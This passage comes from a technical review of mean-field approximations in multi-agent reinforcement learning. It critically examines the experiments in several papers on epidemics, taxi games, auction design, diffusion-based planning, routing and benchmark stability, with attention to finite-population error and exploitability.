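In the first two games, learning one shared policy quickly led to low exploitability. Learning a separate policy for each agent avoids the approximation error in principle, but it struggled to converge and took longer to compute. In the taxi game, a shared network earned a higher average reward than networks that also received each taxi's identity. It also outperformed a set of 1,000 separate networks, using over 95% less computing time. Yardim and He measured only average reward in this game, so the result doesn't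 show whether a taxi could gain by deviating.

Training a policy in the two smaller games took 5 to 20 minutes, while checking it by searching for a best response took about two hours. Even in the epidemic, which has only two states and two actions, a deviator must choose an action for each state at each of 20 steps. That makes 40 choices and about a trillion possible deterministic policies.

Yardim and He also computed the exact mean-field equilibrium of the epidemic and measured its exploitability among 1,000 agents as they increased the differences between agents. The added exploitability stayed very small until the mismatch in rewards or transitions reached about 0.1, then rose. For comparison, a reward mismatch of 0.05 over 20 steps adds as much as 2 to the theoretical bound. Each of the three games was run with only one value of N, so these experiments provide no evidence about how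 fast errors shrink as N grows.

### Auctions designed in the limit

Auctions are a harder test because a small change in a bid can decide whether it wins, so rewards are not Lipschitz. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller who offers many identical goods over several rounds to N bidders, each with a private value for the good. The highest bidders win, pay and leave, though in some versions they can return. Despite the non-Lipschitz rewards, Corecco and colleagues proved that the approximation error is of order 1/√N for policies under which no unused bid level lies exactly at the cut-off. An entropy bonus ensures this by giving every bid some probability.

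They then used the limit to design the auction itself. A neural network with about 200,000 parameters sets how many goods to sell in each round and how much winners pay. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Approximate the bidders' equilibrium with 400 rounds of online mirror descent.
2. Calculate how revenue at this equilibrium would change with each parameter of the network.
3. Adjust the parameters to raise revenue, and start again.

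In the limit model, the resulting auctions earned substantially more than first-price auctions, in which winners pay what they bid. The method also outperformed three others that adjust the network without calculating exact derivatives.

In simulations of the optimised auctions, revenue was very close to the limit value with about 100 bidders. This does not follow from the theorem, whose constants grow in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the lowest probability of any bid. The main experiments have 100 possible bids and, in two of the three settings, goods for 80% of the bidders. In those two settings, one Lipschitz constant in the proof is 1/(0.2ε), which is at least 500. Dividing 500 by √100 gives 50, but a bidder can earn at most 1 in a round.

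Corecco and colleagues also searched for a profitable deviation in a first-price auction with four rounds and 1,000 bidders. They trained one bidder with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the other 999 used the mean-field equilibrium. The trained bidder found no policy that earned more. Exploitability is therefore probably low, but the search used only one learner and one auction format. It did not cover the seller's optimised auctions, which reward different bids. The finite-N tests also left out the longest auction, whose 100 rounds would have given errors more time to grow. The paper reports that auction's revenue only in the infinite-population limit.

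### Planning from recorded data

*Mean-Field Diffuser*, from May 2026, varies N more widely, from 100 to 10,000. The method learns from recorded episodes without trying out new behaviour. It plans with a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into plausible future paths for the agents. It starts with about √N paths and splits them until every agent has one. Each agent takes the first action of its path, and the method then replans from the new states.

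The three test problems are the Ising model, a battle between two armies, and a 50-step version of the Gaussian squeeze task. The table shows returns for 1,000 agents after training on medium-quality data, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

| Method | Ising | Battle | Gaussian squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mean-Field Diffuser* | 87.9 | 75.8 | 83.5 |
| Mean-field diffusion with a different use of rewards | 84.6 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
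| Mean-action Q-learning from recorded data | 83.5 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| Separate diffusion for each agent | 74.3 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| One diffusion for all agents' joint paths | 58.7 | 37.6 | 49.2 |

On data of four quality levels, the method had the best return in 10 of 12 cases with 1,000 agents and in 11 of 12 with 10,000. With 10,000 agents, four methods that model joint behaviour scored below 20. Removing the interaction between paths from the planner lowered its score by 25 points on average. The drop ranged from 12 points in the Ising model to 41 in the squeeze task, where the shared reward depends on every agent's actions.

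The planner's return rises with N and levels off above 5,000 agents. The paper presents this as confirmation that the finite-population error shrinks, but the amount of data also grows with N. Every data set has 1,000 episodes, and each episode supplies one path per agent, so the planner learns from 100,000 paths when N = 100 and from ten million when N = 10,000. The extra data could produce the same rise.

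The paper measures exploitability as the largest gain that any of three deviators found, divided by r_max H/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute reward in one step. With 10,000 agents, this value is below 0.02 in the Ising model and the squeeze, and below 0.05 in the battle.

A value below 0.05 is not evidence of an approximate equilibrium, because even the worst possible policy would score at most 0.02 in the battle. Under the paper's discounted objective, the total rewards of two policies can differ by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ). Dividing this by the paper's scale gives 2/H, which is 0.02 for the battle's planning horizon of H = 100 steps. The downward trend with N is more informative, though each value is still only a lower estimate.

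The experiment on the horizon, H, gives stronger evidence. With 1,000 agents, the shortfall in reward grew like H^1.92 in the battle and H^2.06 in the squeeze, close to the H² in the paper's bound. The fits use horizons of 25, 50 and 100 steps, and each doubling multiplied the shortfall by about 4. If the growth had been exponential, a factor of 4 for the first doubling would have meant a factor of 16 for the second.

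The bound excludes exponential growth by assuming a cap on the product of the horizon and a Lipschitz constant. The measured product is at most 2.3 in the paper's benchmarks, which limits the amplification factor to e^2.3, or about 10. However, the Lipschitz constant describes how the diffusion model's denoising process reacts to small changes, not how the real population does, so a small value doesn't imply that the game is stable.

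Replanning also makes the method more robust than a decentralised policy, because agents who plan again from the current states can react when the population deviates from its predicted path. In the six-state game, they could switch to action A once everybody was on the same side.

### Learning what matters about a crowd

The simulations so far give the learner a description of the crowd. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a neural network can learn a shorter description. In its one-step routing game, drivers travel between 5 origins and 5 destinations through two intermediate layers of 4 nodes each. There are 400 combinations of trip and route but only 56 road links, and the delay on a route depends only on the traffic on its three links.

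The learner receives up to 200,000 rows of data, each containing one driver's trip, route and reward, and a random sample of up to 1,024 other drivers. Makkar and colleagues trained several networks of equal size on these rows to predict rewards, then computed an equilibrium from each network's predictions. With the most data, the results from best to worst were as follows.

1. Networks that received the true link loads, either exact or estimated from the sample (nearly tied).
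2. A network that learned how to encode each sampled driver before averaging.
3. A network that received simple averages of origins, destinations and route choices.
4. A network that received no information about the crowd.

This order was the same for the error in predicted rewards and for exploitability. A network that received the shares of all 400 combinations did worse on average than the one that learned its own encoding, although these shares contain all the relevant information. Sampling noise helps explain this. If all combinations are equally common, estimates from a sample of 1,024 drivers are typically off by 62% for the share of each combination, but by only 12% to 14% for the load on a link.

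The rewards in the study's data come from the exact mean field, and the exploitability is that of the limit game, so the study does not measure finite-population error. But a real group of 1,024 independent drivers would fluctuate as much as the sample, so the result supports the earlier point that the number of agents needed depends on which features of the crowd affect rewards, not on the number of states.

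### Measured and proved rates

None of these experiments establishes that errors shrink as 1/√N. *Mean-Field Diffuser* reports trends consistent with this rate, plus a constant error from imperfect training. The constant makes the rate hard to identify. For example, an error of 0.01 + 0.5/√N falls from 0.06 at N = 100 to 0.015 at N = 10,000, a factor of 4, whereas 1/√N alone would fall by a factor of 10. A power law fitted to these two values would have an exponent of about −0.3 instead of −0.5. Testing the same policy at every N, and separately measuring its error in the mean-field limit, would remove most of this ambiguity.

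In some of the games, 1/√N may not be the right rate to look for. The delay on a link in the routing game of Makkar and colleagues is a quadratic function of its load, so random fluctuations would change the average delay only by order 1/N. In the Ising model, the error may shrink more slowly than 1/√N, because each agent responds to just four neighbours, however large the group is.

The simulations are more informative about the size of the error. For average outcomes in short games, the mean-field limit is accurate with a few dozen to about 100 agents. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, returns with 10,000 agents stopped improving once the planner used 50 to 100 representative agents. There is less evidence on individual incentives, and the clearest tests use 1,000 or 2,000 players.

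Yardim and He found low exploitability in an epidemic with 1,000 agents, but general bounds would require far more agents to guarantee this. For a similar epidemic with the same number of agents and the first section's infection and recovery rates (0.8 and 0.2), the general recursion gives an upper bound of about 1,600 on the distance between the crowd and the mean field by the last of 20 steps, although the largest possible distance is 2.

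### Do the benchmarks contain unstable games?

The good results could also be due to the choice of games, because errors grow exponentially only when the population affects transitions and stays near a tipping point.

| Benchmark | Effect of the crowd on transitions | Can fluctuations grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Ising model, one-step routing | None, only one step | No |
| Rock-paper-scissors | None | No |
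| Epidemic | Infection | Yes, when few are infected |
| Taxis | Traffic jams | Yes, near the onset of a jam |
| Auctions | Decides who wins and leaves | Little time in 4 or 5 rounds |
| Battle | Armies reduce each other | Probably |

The epidemic model could amplify errors, but Yardim and He start it with about half of the population infected. At that point, with the rates above and everybody going out, one step multiplies a small error by 0.8. The factor falls to 0.4 as the infected share approaches 75%. An outbreak that starts with 1% of the population infected would be a harder test.

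In the taxi game, the probability that a taxi gets stuck rises in proportion to the number of taxis in its cell, up to 0.7. If all the taxis in a cell try to leave, one more taxi raises the expected number stuck by about twice this probability, or about 1.4 when the probability is just below 0.7. So if taxis concentrate in a cell by chance, the concentration can grow for a short time. But the experiment did not compare the real distribution of taxis with the mean field.

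The battle benchmark is closest to the known counterexample. In a simple model of combat, each soldier eliminates an enemy with probability q per step, so armies of sizes a and b shrink to a − qb and b − qa. The difference grows by a factor of 1 + q, while the total shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. With q = 0.05, a lead of 1% of all remaining soldiers becomes 7.4% after 20 steps. Two equal armies stay equal in the limit, but when the armies are finite, chance gives one side a lead that grows. The published results for this benchmark are returns and exploitability within teams, which don't show whether the limit predicts the course of a battle.

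Simulating the six-state game itself would be a test that needs little computation. With 1,000 players, herding is typically complete by the third round, so the failure would appear within a few steps. None of the experiments above starts a population at such a tipping point and tracks its distance from the mean field.

### Simulated and real populations

These experiments all use simulated agents that follow the model's rules. The experiments can therefore test what happens when the population is finite, but not whether real drivers or bidders respond to a crowd as the model assumes.

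To test a mean-field model on a real population, researchers could estimate drivers' preferences from past traffic, predict the effect of a new toll, and compare the prediction with the traffic afterwards. With 100,000 drivers who choose independently, chance would typically move a road's share by at most about 0.16 percentage points. An error of several points would therefore suggest wrong rewards, unmodelled differences between drivers or a different equilibrium, unless the dynamics amplify small fluctuations. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.
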